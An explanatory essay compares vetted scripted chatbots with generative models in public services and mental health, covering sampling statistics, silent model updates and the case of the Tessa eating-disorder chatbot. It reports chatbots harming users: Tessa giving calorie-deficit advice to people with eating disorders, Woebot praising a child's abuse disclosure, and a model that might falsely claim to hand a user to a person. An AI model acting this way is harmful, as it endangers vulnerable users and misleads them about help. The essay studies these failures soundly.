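# Risks of replacing vetted scripted systems with generative models

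## How scripted and generative systems work and how each is checked

Chatbots that answer the public's questions about tax, health, banking or benefits follow one of two broad designs. A scripted, or rule-based, system can send only replies that people wrote in advance, which it selects using menus, rules or a classifier (a statistical program that sorts text into categories). A generative model composes a new reply each time. It is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many organizations have replaced scripted systems with generative models, and some have given models work that trained staff used to do under supervision.

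Much of the worry about replacing scripted systems with generative ones concerns vetting. A reply is vetted if qualified people have checked it, or a study has tested it, before the public sees it. Validation is broader, and means the evidence that a particular version of a system does its job safely for a particular group of users. Operators check both kinds of system, but they check different things in each, as following a single question through both shows.

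### One question, two systems

The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) runs AI Answers, a generative service for questions about Canadian government programs. In an exchange the office published as typical, a user writes that their tax refunds arrive by direct deposit but their Old Age Security, the public pension, still comes by cheque.

Suppose the message goes to a scripted chatbot instead. The program tries to match it to an intent, a label for something users want, such as "set up direct deposit". The intent leads to a node in a decision tree, a branching plan of every turn the conversation can take. That node may hold a follow-up question with two buttons, "tax refund" and "pension", each leading to a further node. At the end of the branch, the program sends a stored reply. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes the same mechanism,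 in which decision trees or keyword lists trigger "preset, limited responses". If whoever wrote the tree foresaw people with direct deposit for one program and not the other, the user gets the right text. If not, the words "refunds" and "direct deposit" probably lead to instructions that this user has already followed. Either way, somebody wrote the reply in advance, and the next user to reach that node will get the same one.

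Woebot, a therapy chatbot launched in 2017, used a more elaborate matching step. Its maker, Woebot Health (2024), gives the example of a user who types a worry that coworkers don't like them. Classifiers tag the message as stress or anxiety plus a relationship problem, and the program asks the user whether that sounds right before it opens a prepared conversation. Other classifiers sorted the user's mood and current activity, detected when a reply didn't address the prompt, and looked for language that might signal a crisis. Some matching was much cruder. According to Built In's *This Mental Health Chatbot Uses Humor to Get Users to Open Up*, the words "drinking coffee" brought up a stock joke about warm oil.

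AI Answers has no such tree. The Experience Office has described its main parts, and the UK Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a similar service stage by stage. Before any model writes an answer, software screens the message. Canada's AI Answers blocks personal identifying information, and GOV.UK Chat applies a guardrail, a check on a model's input or output that is meant to stop unsafe or off-topic text. An LLM then sorts the message (a greeting, a request for advice, a question that official guidance can answer) and picks a response strategy from a set the developers fixed beforehand. This step is fairly similar to a script's intent matching.

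Next the service searches government pages for passages close in meaning to the message, even where the wording differs. GOV.UK Chat searches page sections that its developers have already split up and labelled, and it gives more weight to current documents. AI Answers downloads pages when the user asks, because they change so often. Software then combines standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the user's message into the prompt, which is everything the model receives. Giving a model passages from approved documents and instructions to answer from them is called retrieval-augmented generation.

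The model then writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities at each step. To take invented numbers, if the most likely token had a 95% chance at every step of a 50-token reply, the chance of getting exactly that reply would be 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. Most people who asked the same question would see different wording, usually with the same meaning, though nothing in the procedure ensures that. Operators can set the software to take the most likely token every time, which removes most of the variation for identical prompts. A differently phrased question, or a search that returns a different page, still leads to new text.

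A final guardrail checks the finished reply, and this check can be simple. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial of a generative version of Woebot, describes a list of banned words and a test of the output's format. Such checks also take time. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, and showing the text as the model writes it would mean redesigning some of the guardrails, presumably because those guardrails check the complete answer.

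The Canadian pensioner learned from the reply that the two programs do not share deposit details automatically, that Old Age Security needs a separate sign-up, and that the change may take one or two payment cycles. Below the reply was a link to the official page. The reply was good and addressed the actual confusion, but no official had read it before the user did.

### How experts vet a script

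In an essay on why rule-based systems suited healthcare better, Woebot Health, which had a commercial interest in the contrast with ChatGPT, described how it checked its chatbot. It said that its own writers, trained in cognitive behavioral therapy and related approaches, wrote everything the chatbot sent, and that its clinicians reviewed it. For programs meant for clinical use, the company also had the lines rated for treatment fidelity, meaning how closely the interactions as a whole resembled the best evidence-based treatment. The classifiers needed a separate check because they are statistical. Staff monitored their precision (for example, the share of messages tagged as sleep problems that really were about sleep problems) and their recall (the share of all messages about sleep problems that got the tag).

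Sign-off in health services can be more formal, and it covers changes as well as first drafts. Call handlers on England's NHS 111 line work through a set of questions called NHS Pathways. Licensed clinicians write the questions, and an independent group of senior clinicians from the medical colleges scrutinizes them to guard against under-triage (advising less urgent care than the case needs) and over-triage (advising more urgent care than it needs). Changes go out in numbered, dated releases. The note for Release 52.2.0, which NHS Pathways (2026) made available on 29 June 2026, lists new time limits for dental cases and a revision of every pathway that assesses a torn-off nail. eConsult, a company that takes patients' histories through online questionnaires, describes a similar process in which a clinician drafts each template, a board of at least six people edits and approves it, and a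 review follows at least once a year.

Because a tree has a finite number of branches, testers can check every one. Google Cloud's *Test cases*, the manual for a widely used chatbot-building tool, describes a method in which a tester holds a conversation with the bot and saves it as a "golden" case. After any later change, the software replays the user's side and compares the new results with the saved ones turn by turn. The test fails if a message now matches a different intent or leads to a different page of the tree. A coverage report lists which transitions and intents the saved cases have and have not tested.

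A few scripts have also been tested in clinical studies. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports a trial in which 70 students were randomly assigned to two weeks of Woebot or to an e-book on depression. The Woebot group ended with lower depression scores (11.1 against 13.7 on a 27-point scale). The trial was small and unblinded, and Woebot's maker took part. Still, Woebot used the same decision tree for every participant throughout, so the result applies to an identifiable product.

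These checks can miss a reply that is acceptable on its own but wrong for the message it answers. Reviewers approve sentences, and testers confirm that known messages reach the right ones, but users can type anything. In December 2018 the BBC sent Woebot a message posing as a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex. *Is the Automation of Digital Mental Health Ethical?* reports that Woebot expressed sympathy and then praised the child's care about connection as "really kind of beautiful". A person had written that line for another situation, and the matching step selected it for this one, so line-by-line review did not prevent the failure. According to *2.3.1 Safety*, Woebot's creators then updated the software and added a check that users were over 18.

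### How teams check a generative system

Nobody can read a generative system's replies in advance, so its operators check the procedure that produces them and a sample of the results. They usually start with a test set, a fixed list of questions with known good answers, and rerun it after each change. The Government Digital Service scores GOV.UK Chat on six criteria. One is groundedness, which means that an answer strictly follows the passages the search retrieved. Factual accuracy and completeness get separate scores because a grounded answer can still mislead if the search found the wrong passage or the answer leaves out a condition the user needed to know.

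Experts also score real answers. Specialists at the UK tax authority have scored GOV.UK Chat's replies and compared them with examples written by content designers, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*. This work is slow, and the share of answers reviewed varies widely. In the first public pilot, users asked 23,838 questions, and the Government Digital Service scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, about 4.5%. In the much smaller app pilot, it reviewed the answers to 1,338 of 2,670 questions. The Canada.ca Experience Office reports that experts evaluated 30% of the 7,851 questions across its three trials.

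To check more answers, teams have a second LLM grade them, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". It is cheap enough to run on every version, but the judge can also be wrong, so someone has to compare its grades with experts' grades. In its third trial, the Canadian office used automatic scoring for only 174 of 1,155 evaluations, all on similar answers to similar questions.

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people try to make the system misbehave. The UK's AI Security Institute did this for GOV.UK Chat before the public could use it. In the two pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the service into giving an inappropriate answer, and the Government Digital Service reports that its guardrails stopped all of them. After launch, staff read conversation logs, and automatic monitors flag suspect answers for human review. Staff also have to watch for silent updates, which are changes a supplier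 makes to a system without the knowledge or approval of the organization using it. The organization has no NHS-style release notes for these changes unless the supplier provides them.

Most of this work produces an accuracy rate. The Canada Revenue Agency put the accuracy of its new generative chatbot at about 90% before release. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that the agency acknowledged it could not confirm the real-world figure without reviewing every interaction. A decent random sample would in fact estimate that figure well enough, but the rate would not show whether a particular answer is correct. With a scripted system, reviewers can vouch for the specific sentence a user sees.

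### Why organizations switch

Scripted chatbots frustrate users in consistent ways. In Fitzpatrick and colleagues' 2017 trial of Woebot, ten students said that the chatbot failed to understand them, four that it got stuck in a loop and two that it repeated itself. A reporter for Scientific American noticed that Woebot and a rival, Wysa, responded in much the same way whatever the worry. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies that report the same criticisms, and a review in which 92.5% of mental health chatbots relied entirely on decision trees.

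In banking, these misreadings can cause people to lose legal protection. The CFPB warned in a 2023 report that a bank's chatbot may not recognize that a customer is disputing a charge (Consumer Finance Monitor, *New CFPB report highlights concerns with growing use of chatbots*, 2023). Customers who cannot find the right words end up in "loops of repetitive, unhelpful jargon" (quoted in Inman, *Regulators are tracking complaints about deficient financial chatbots*, 2023). Scripts can also be wrong. Canada's auditor general found that Charlie, the tax agency's rule-based chatbot, gave correct information about a third of the time (CFJC Today, *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI*, 2025).

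A script also cannot answer questions its writers did not foresee, and each new topic requires more writing and sign-off. A model connected to a search engine can cover new topics immediately. In its first trial, AI Answers took questions on more than 120 government tasks, with 8.4% of the questions in languages other than English and French. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026) write in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* that LLMs cope better with the long, emotionally complicated exchanges that often overwhelmed older systems. Cost is also a factor. Rohit Chopra, then director of the CFPB, said that financial institutions were steering people toward chatbots "to reduce costs".

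The drawback of this flexibility is hallucination, which the Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) defines as a response that contains incorrect information but presents it as fact. Unlike getting stuck in a loop, a fluent wrong answer doesn't show the user that the chatbot has failed.

Some developers have explored hybrid systems, in which a model does part of the work and fixed scripts or rules do the rest. In *AI at Woebot Health*, Woebot's product leads, Gallagher and Srinivasan (2023), favored using an LLM to interpret the user's message and then sending text that a person had written.

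### Three kinds of swap

In the most direct kind of replacement, a generative model takes over from a script. In November 2025, the Canada Revenue Agency upgraded its chatbot Charlie, which had answered from what Barrie 360 called pre-determined scripts, to a generative version. The model's answers replace the approved wording. If an organization keeps the old script in working order, it can still carry out a rollback, which means withdrawing the new system and returning to the earlier one or to people.

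In other cases, a generative model replaces people whose work somebody reviews. The CFPB expected strong financial incentives to move customers away from help in person, by phone and through live chat. No one approves a call handler's sentences in advance either, but replacing call handlers can remove the safeguards of training, supervision and a colleague to ask about unusual cases. It can also leave fewer records to review. According to Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services*, the agency stores transcripts of chats with live agents for quality assurance, but keeps users' questions to the generative assistant only temporarily during the interaction and does not otherwise store their chat history. Privacy is a good reason for this, but it prevents reviewers from checking those conversations later. The assistant does offer signed-in users a handoff, or transfer to a person, during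 office hours.

In the third case, people read a model's summary instead of the vetted web pages. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes GOV.UK Chat, which launched in May 2026, as intended to spare people a call to a helpline or a search through more than 80,000 pages of guidance. The vetted text is still one click below the answer, so a careful reader can compare the two. But nobody has vetted which page the search picked, which conditions the summary kept, or how it joined facts from separate programs, as happened in the reply about pension cheques. The pages themselves are also sometimes wrong. When Canadian departments graded AI Answers' replies about their own programs, the employment department discovered that its site had outdated instructions for submitting forms.

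## Why evidence for the old system does not cover the new one

A thoroughly vetted scripted system has passed five checks:

- Qualified people have read every reply it can send.
- A study has measured how its users fared.
- The version in use is the version that people tested.
- The system can discuss only the topics its writers chose.
- Staff have tested the route from the chatbot to a person.

Few scripts have passed all five checks. Replacing a script with a generative model affects each check differently, and only some of the old evidence still applies.

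The sign-off on scripted replies stops applying as soon as a generative model replaces them, because users no longer receive the approved text. The exception is a hybrid system that still sends text a person wrote.

Study results don't carry over either. A trial measures the effect of what its participants received, and a generative version of Woebot would send different messages from the decision tree that students used in 2017, even if it kept the name and style of therapy. Small changes in wording can matter, and Golden and Aboujaoude give the example of the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire that researchers tested with fixed wording, order and answer options. A model that paraphrases the questions or works them into a conversation may change how people answer, so the scores are provisional until someone compares the two formats. Trials of generative systems have the same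 limitation. In the trial of Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, clinicians reviewed every message before participants saw it, so the results are weak evidence of how Therabot would perform alone.

A script stays the same until someone edits it, whereas a supplier can change a hosted model at any time. An organization that runs a model on its own computers can freeze the version, but many organizations use hosted models.

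A tax script cannot give bad advice about chest pain, because it contains no text about chest pain. A general model can discuss both subjects, and only instructions and guardrails keep it to tax. Ruani argues in *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist* that systems built for one domain are easier to audit than "everything chatbots". A general model on a tax agency's website falls somewhere between the two, and testers have to find out how reliably it stays on tax.

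Some of the old system's evidence about transfers to a person still applies. In a scripted system, particular menu choices or keywords trigger a transfer, and testers can try every branch that leads to one. If the new system keeps the same transfer button, the queue behind it works as before. But if a model decides when to offer a transfer, someone has to measure how often it offers one to people who need it. A model can also write that it is connecting the user when no transfer has begun.

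### Reading every reply or reading a sample

Suppose a scripted chatbot has 400 approved replies. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each can read them all in 20 hours and consider what would happen if the wrong person received it. The remaining risk is that the program picks the wrong reply or finds none. Testers can only estimate that risk by sampling, and it can be serious, as when Woebot answered a message about child abuse with praise. Still, the worst the program can do is send one of 400 known replies at the wrong moment or fail to send the one the user needed.

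With a generative model, reviewers have to sample the replies themselves. How much does a clean sample prove? Let p be the probability that a reply contains a serious error, meaning one that could cause harm if the user followed the reply. If reviewers check n independent replies, the chance that they find no serious errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on p, statisticians look for the error rate at which a clean sample would be only 5% likely:

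(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the "rule of three", the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n after n reviews that find no errors. Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that no trial participant experienced, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The table applies the rule to a service that sends 10,000 replies a day.

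| Clean reviews | Upper 95% bound on the error rate | Serious errors a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every ten days |

Showing that the rate of serious errors is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean reviews. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure as 29,956. At two minutes per reply, the reviews take 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year for one person. If the reviewers find a single serious error, the number of reviews they need rises to about 47,000. A service that sends 10,000 replies a day and meets this target exactly will still make one serious error a day on average.

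Real samples are usually much smaller. If staff had found no serious errors in the 1,084 answers they scored in GOV.UK Chat's first public pilot, the upper bound on the serious error rate would still have been 0.28%, or about 66 serious errors across the pilot's 23,838 questions. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in AI developers' safety tests, where 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failures and so give only an upper bound on the failure rate.

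Under the rule, testing for common errors takes fewer replies. Kaur calculates that 299 error-free replies are enough to rule out an error rate of 1%, so a few days of careful reading can expose a model that often makes mistakes.

### Limits of the rule of three

The formula treats replies as independent, but replies to the same user aren't. If a user describes their situation wrongly at the start, every later reply may build on the mistake. Each new prompt also includes the model's earlier replies, so its early errors tend to persist. Engineers know this pattern from older software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), which concerns nuclear plants and self-driving cars, describes how failures cluster when a system receives a run of inputs it handles badly, or when one failure corrupts its internal state.

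A standard correction divides the number of replies by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is the correlation between replies in the same conversation, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (they all succeed or fail together). With ten replies per conversation and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 30,000 replies carry about as much information as 15,800 independent ones. With a ρ of 1, they carry only as much as 3,000. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation, but correlation always makes a clean sample less convincing.

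Counting conversations is safer, but the choice of which ones to count matters a great deal. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a generative mental health chatbot whose maker employs most of the paper's authors. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found none in which a user at risk of suicide or self-harm failed to get crisis resources. The paper uses the rule of three to put an upper bound of 0.50% on the share of all conversations in which Ash misses someone at risk. But only six of the 600 users were at risk. With n = 6, solving (1 − p)⁶ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 39% on the share of at-risk users whom Ash misses. A wider audit of 20,000 conversations in the same paper offers better evidence. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations with signs of risk that a separate safety classifier had missed, and Ash had given crisis resources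 in 77 of them.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice half, the bound doubles to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" reported to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

Testers also have to ask each question more than once, because a model's answer can change from one run to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 times on each harmful request in a set, and found that a single reply differed from the majority verdict for about 7.5% of requests. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) put 45 medical cases to each model ten times. One model, o4-mini-high, got 20 of the cases right in some runs and wrong in others.

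More reviews can reduce all of these problems, but they can't fix a test set that differs from what users will ask. Kaur shows this by supposing that a model fails on only one type of question. If that type is almost absent from the test and common after launch, the test can find no errors however often the model fails in use. We can therefore use a clean result to bound the error rate after launch only if the test questions are like the ones users ask.

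The old chatbot's logs can supply test questions, but people wrote those messages for a system that offered buttons and recognized short phrases. With a system that accepts whole paragraphs, they will probably tell longer stories, ask more follow-up questions and raise new topics. Benefit rules and the time of year also change what people ask. Some messages would be hard for any tester to invent. One Ash user created a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colors for the level of danger, and the safety classifier did not flag later messages that used only the code.

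### How a change of version undoes a test result

Even a perfect test describes the system only as it was when it was tested. Changing the model can alter any reply. A new line in the prompt can do the same; for example, a request for shorter answers can lead the model to drop a condition. A rewritten page in the document store can change which passage the search finds. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) therefore lists changes to the model, the prompt templates or the search ranking, and major updates to the documents, as reasons to rerun the test set.

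Suppliers control some of these settings. The supplier of Tessa, a US eating disorder charity's chatbot, added a generative feature to what had been a scripted program. Supplier faults can also change how a system behaves. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite three bugs at Anthropic in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests without any change to the interface. In their own tests, the same model wrote database code that passed every check one day and failed a security-related check the next. They suspect a silent update, but they ran each request only three to five times, so chance could also explain the difference.

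*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compares three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on 14 scripted conversations, most of them about emotional distress. Each conversation had ten user messages, and each model went through it five times with identical instructions. An LLM judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The average score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. The score for advice safety, which penalizes harmful advice and advice best left to professionals, fell from 9.70 to 9.28 overall and from 9.68 to 7.64 in a scenario about panic attacks.

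The combined score barely moved (9.07 to 9.20, a difference that could easily be chance), so an operator who watched only that number would have missed both changes. The study has two weaknesses: no clinician scored the replies, and the comparison mixes the effects of model size and age because GPT-5-mini was the smallest model of its generation. But an operator who switched between these models would have faced the same combined effects.

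The measured difference between versions of a model can depend heavily on the test. Stamatis and colleagues gave the same suicide and self-harm prompts to three versions of GPT-5. They judged 12% of GPT-5's replies harmful, 44% of GPT-5.1's and 29% of GPT-5.2's. On two other safety tests, all three versions scored close to 100%, so those tests alone would have shown little difference. These were general models without the instructions and guardrails of a finished mental health product, and the paper's main authors sell a competing product.

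Updates can also bring large improvements. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model before and after an update that October. On deliberately difficult conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy rose from 27% to 93%. Accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 46% to 44%. OpenAI wrote the mental health test after the earlier version had launched, so test results from before that launch could not have revealed the weakness. A model may pass all of an operator's tests because those tests miss its weaknesses.

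A script can show the same approved warning every time, while a model may leave it out. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional in 26.3% of a 2022 model's answers to medical questions, but in only 0.97% of answers from 2025 models. Those figures exclude advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* included such advice and found a disclaimer or referral in 99% of responses, so the models were still cautious. An organization that needs particular wording can easily prevent its loss by having the software add it to every reply.

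Operators can find less obvious changes by sending the same questions to the old and new versions and comparing the results. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, for example from an answer to a handoff. A low share is weak reassurance by itself, because both versions may answer a question but only one correctly. Someone still has to score the content of the answers. Alarms on live traffic can catch some of what these comparisons miss.

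### When the old validation was weak

Often nobody tested the scripted systems well, so the argument so far, which assumes that someone did, is too favorable to them. Keeman and Keeman cite early systematic reviews which found that studies of health chatbots rarely evaluated patient safety. Even Woebot, which had a published trial, had little evidence about rare harms. About half of the 70 students in that trial used it, so even if none of them had come to harm, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 9% on the rate of harm. According to Kopka and colleagues, some symptom checkers from before LLMs approached the accuracy of medical professionals, while others did worse than chance.

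A scripted system can fail even when reviewers have approved every reply. The rules a reply describes may have changed since it was approved years ago, and a frozen version preserves old mistakes. A script can also do harm when someone describes suicidal thoughts in words the program doesn't recognize, because it may send an approved menu instead of help. A fair comparison has to count such failures against the script.

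Generative systems also allow testing on a scale that few scripts have had. In the audit of Ash, an LLM judge screened all 20,000 conversations, and clinicians had to read only the 344 that the judge had flagged and the safety classifier had missed. Developers can also estimate the risk of rare failures before they happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, estimates how likely each test question is to produce an unwanted reply, even if that chance is tiny. The researchers take the ten riskiest questions, fit a line to how the highest risks grow as the number of questions increases, and extend that line to larger numbers. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

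That is impressive, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a crisis helpline. The method also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. More testing reduces uncertainty about a model's replies, but it can't provide the certainty that comes from reading all of them.

The case for keeping the script is strongest where experts have read all of it and keep it current, the range of questions is narrow, and one wrong sentence could cause serious injury, as with instructions for taking a medicine. In such cases, checking any realistic sample of the generative model's answers cannot give as much assurance as reading the whole script, and the script takes little work to keep.

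The critics of old validation are right about scripts that nobody tested properly, or that often fail, on subjects where users can spot and correct a mistake. The Canadian tax chatbot Charlie answered a third of questions correctly. A model that answers 90% of a random sample of 300 correctly is clearly more accurate than a script like that, and showing this doesn't require 30,000 reviews. The model's rarer errors could still be more dangerous than the script's, so reviewers should grade the severity of errors as well as count them.

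A script's poor performance is not evidence that its replacement works well. Salako and Zhao describe research in which an old system's record can support claims about a new one when there is separate evidence that the new system is "no worse" in the same conditions. For a chatbot, gathering that evidence means asking both systems the same questions and scoring all responses, including non-answers, by the same rules. An organization that has never measured its script can most easily do so while the script is still running.

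## Case reports from helplines

Tessa, the eating disorder charity's chatbot whose supplier added a generative feature, had been tested in a randomized trial and through months of transcript review. In May 2023 it gave dieting advice to people who said they had eating disorders. The charity, the supplier and the researchers who wrote the script disagreed in public about how this happened. Their statements make it fairly clear where the checking stopped, but much less clear how many people received the advice.

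### The script and its trial

The chatbot Tessa was based on Student Bodies, an online course that used cognitive behavioral therapy to reduce people's worries about their weight and shape. The course worked best with a human moderator, who spent over 45 minutes with participants, according to MDedge. In 2018, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, gave the researchers money to look for ways technology could reach people who get no treatment. The team, which included Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St. Louis and C. Barr Taylor of Palo Alto University, turned the course into an introduction and eight set conversations. Tessa ran on the platform of X2AI, a company later renamed Cass.

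Tessa's platform used a classifier to judge whether a user's message was positive, negative or unclear, and the program picked a prewritten reply to match. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that because of this classifier, Tessa was never truly rule-based. Experts could still read every reply the program chose from.

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how experts spent six months reviewing transcripts from Tessa, a scripted chatbot. The transcripts contained 52,129 messages from 2,409 users and about 105,000 from Tessa. Reading them took at most 60 hours, and the team also held eight one-hour meetings. Some exchanges were alarming. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one wrote "When I was underweight and could see my bones", and Tessa's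 stored reply called it "awesome" that they could recognize such a moment. Another user gave "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal, and Tessa told them to pat themselves on the back. The team changed the second reply to thank users for thinking about the question. According to the paper, the new reply no longer praised the idea of not eating but still didn't address it.

Some of the problems came from X2AI's own modules, which ran alongside the researchers' script and responded to keywords. After one user wrote that negative conversations were "only hurting myself", the crisis module asked about suicide and the conversation got stuck in a loop. The researchers switched off the platform features they didn't need but kept the crisis module. From March 10, 2020 onward, they reviewed another 26,305 lines of user messages and found only minor errors. Chan and colleagues still advised operators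 to keep reading transcripts after a program is finished, because any change can introduce new faults. One of their own changes, a reminder message, had broken the function that let users unsubscribe.

The trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa (352) or a waiting list (348) and followed them for six months. Worries about weight and shape fell about a fifth of a standard deviation further in the Tessa group at both three and six months. Overall eating disorder symptoms were lower at three months (by 0.29 standard deviations) but not at six. Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women had adopted thinness as an ideal. The odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high with Tessa (odds ratio 2.13 at six months, 95% confidence interval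 1.26 to 3.59).

These benefits are modest, and it is easy to do better than a waiting list. Evelyn Attia, a Columbia University psychiatrist on NEDA's research council, told MDedge that the design made it hard to know whether Tessa worked better than other kinds of help. Still, Tessa had more evidence behind it than most scripted chatbots have had. That evidence was about prevention. In the work Chan and colleagues describe, the team excluded people who screened positive for an eating disorder and told them how to reach NEDA's human helpline.

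### The supplier's update and the first complaints

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022, about two months after the trial was published. Later that year, Cass added a feature that could write new replies, which its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called an "enhanced question and answer feature". Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the fullest account of what followed.

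In the older transcripts, from 2020, Tessa often replied to users' questions by saying it had no answer. This frustrated people, and a supplier would naturally want to fix it. But these replies also kept Tessa from discussing anything its writers had not prepared. The transcripts suggest that the question-answering feature mattered so much because it removed that limit.

In October 2022, Tessa told Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder association in Massachusetts, to choose fruit over an "unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the text soon disappeared. Rauws said a similar problem occurred in early 2023, this time with the generative feature, and that Cass dealt with it as soon as NEDA reported it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said she didn't know which incident he meant.

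### The end of the human helpline

NEDA had also run a helpline for more than 20 years, with a handful of paid staff and many volunteers. Nearly 70,000 people used it in its last full year. On March 31, 2023, four days after the staff formally notified NEDA of their vote to unionize, the charity told them it would close the helpline. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* quotes a recording in which the board chair spoke of "a transition to Tessa" around June 1.

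NEDA denied that the union had anything to do with the closure. It cited a doubling of contacts since before the pandemic, more callers in crisis, legal liability, and waits of 6 to 11 days for replies to some messages. Those delays were a real failing. Thompson later said that the helpline and the chatbot were separate decisions and that NEDA never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection. That account is hard to reconcile with the recording. The closure would have left people who already had eating disorders with a program that the researchers had tested as prevention.

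Some helpline volunteers could have spotted problems. Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* reports that NEDA asked volunteers to become "testers" for its chatbot, Tessa, after it had already announced the helpline's closure. One volunteer who tried Tessa told WHYY that it sent links unrelated to her questions.

As late as May, NEDA was telling Vice that Tessa followed "predetermined pathways", and Fitzsimmons-Craft was telling reporters that it couldn't "go off the rails". Saying this to journalists would have been reckless if either had known about the generative feature, so the statements are decent evidence that NEDA and the researchers believed the script was still running unchanged.

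### Maxwell's test

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa over the Memorial Day weekend, prompted by news of the closure. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and when the reply included "healthy eating habits", she asked for more detail. Over 35 minutes, Tessa advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories, and weigh herself every day. It also suggested measuring her body fat with skin calipers, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*.

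Other people got similar answers. The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023) describes how Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, told Tessa that she had one and that her therapist had advised against losing weight. When she asked how many calories to cut, Tessa again answered 500 to 1,000 a day. Jamie Drago, who worked for a treatment company, was told 500 to 750. Slightly different figures are to be expected if a model writes each answer afresh, but they don't prove that Tessa's did.

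A NEDA vice president called Maxwell's account "a flat out lie", then deleted the comment after seeing her screenshots. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after receiving the screenshots. Thompson said it would stay offline until NEDA and the original researchers had revalidated all its content.

Doctors told the Wall Street Journal that Tessa's advice could be generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health. It is dangerous for someone with anorexia. Such a failure is harder to catch than an invented fact. Rauws said in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) that the feature used only authoritative sources and that the weight-loss answer recommended consulting a healthcare provider. If so, the answers could still have passed a groundedness test, because authoritative sources for the general public do recommend calorie deficits. Catching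 the problem would have required a reviewer who knew who the users were.

The problem does not seem limited to Cass. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, researchers posed as teenagers and asked general chatbots about eating and weight. The advice ranged from recommending balanced diets to encouraging restrictive eating.

### Who was right about the update

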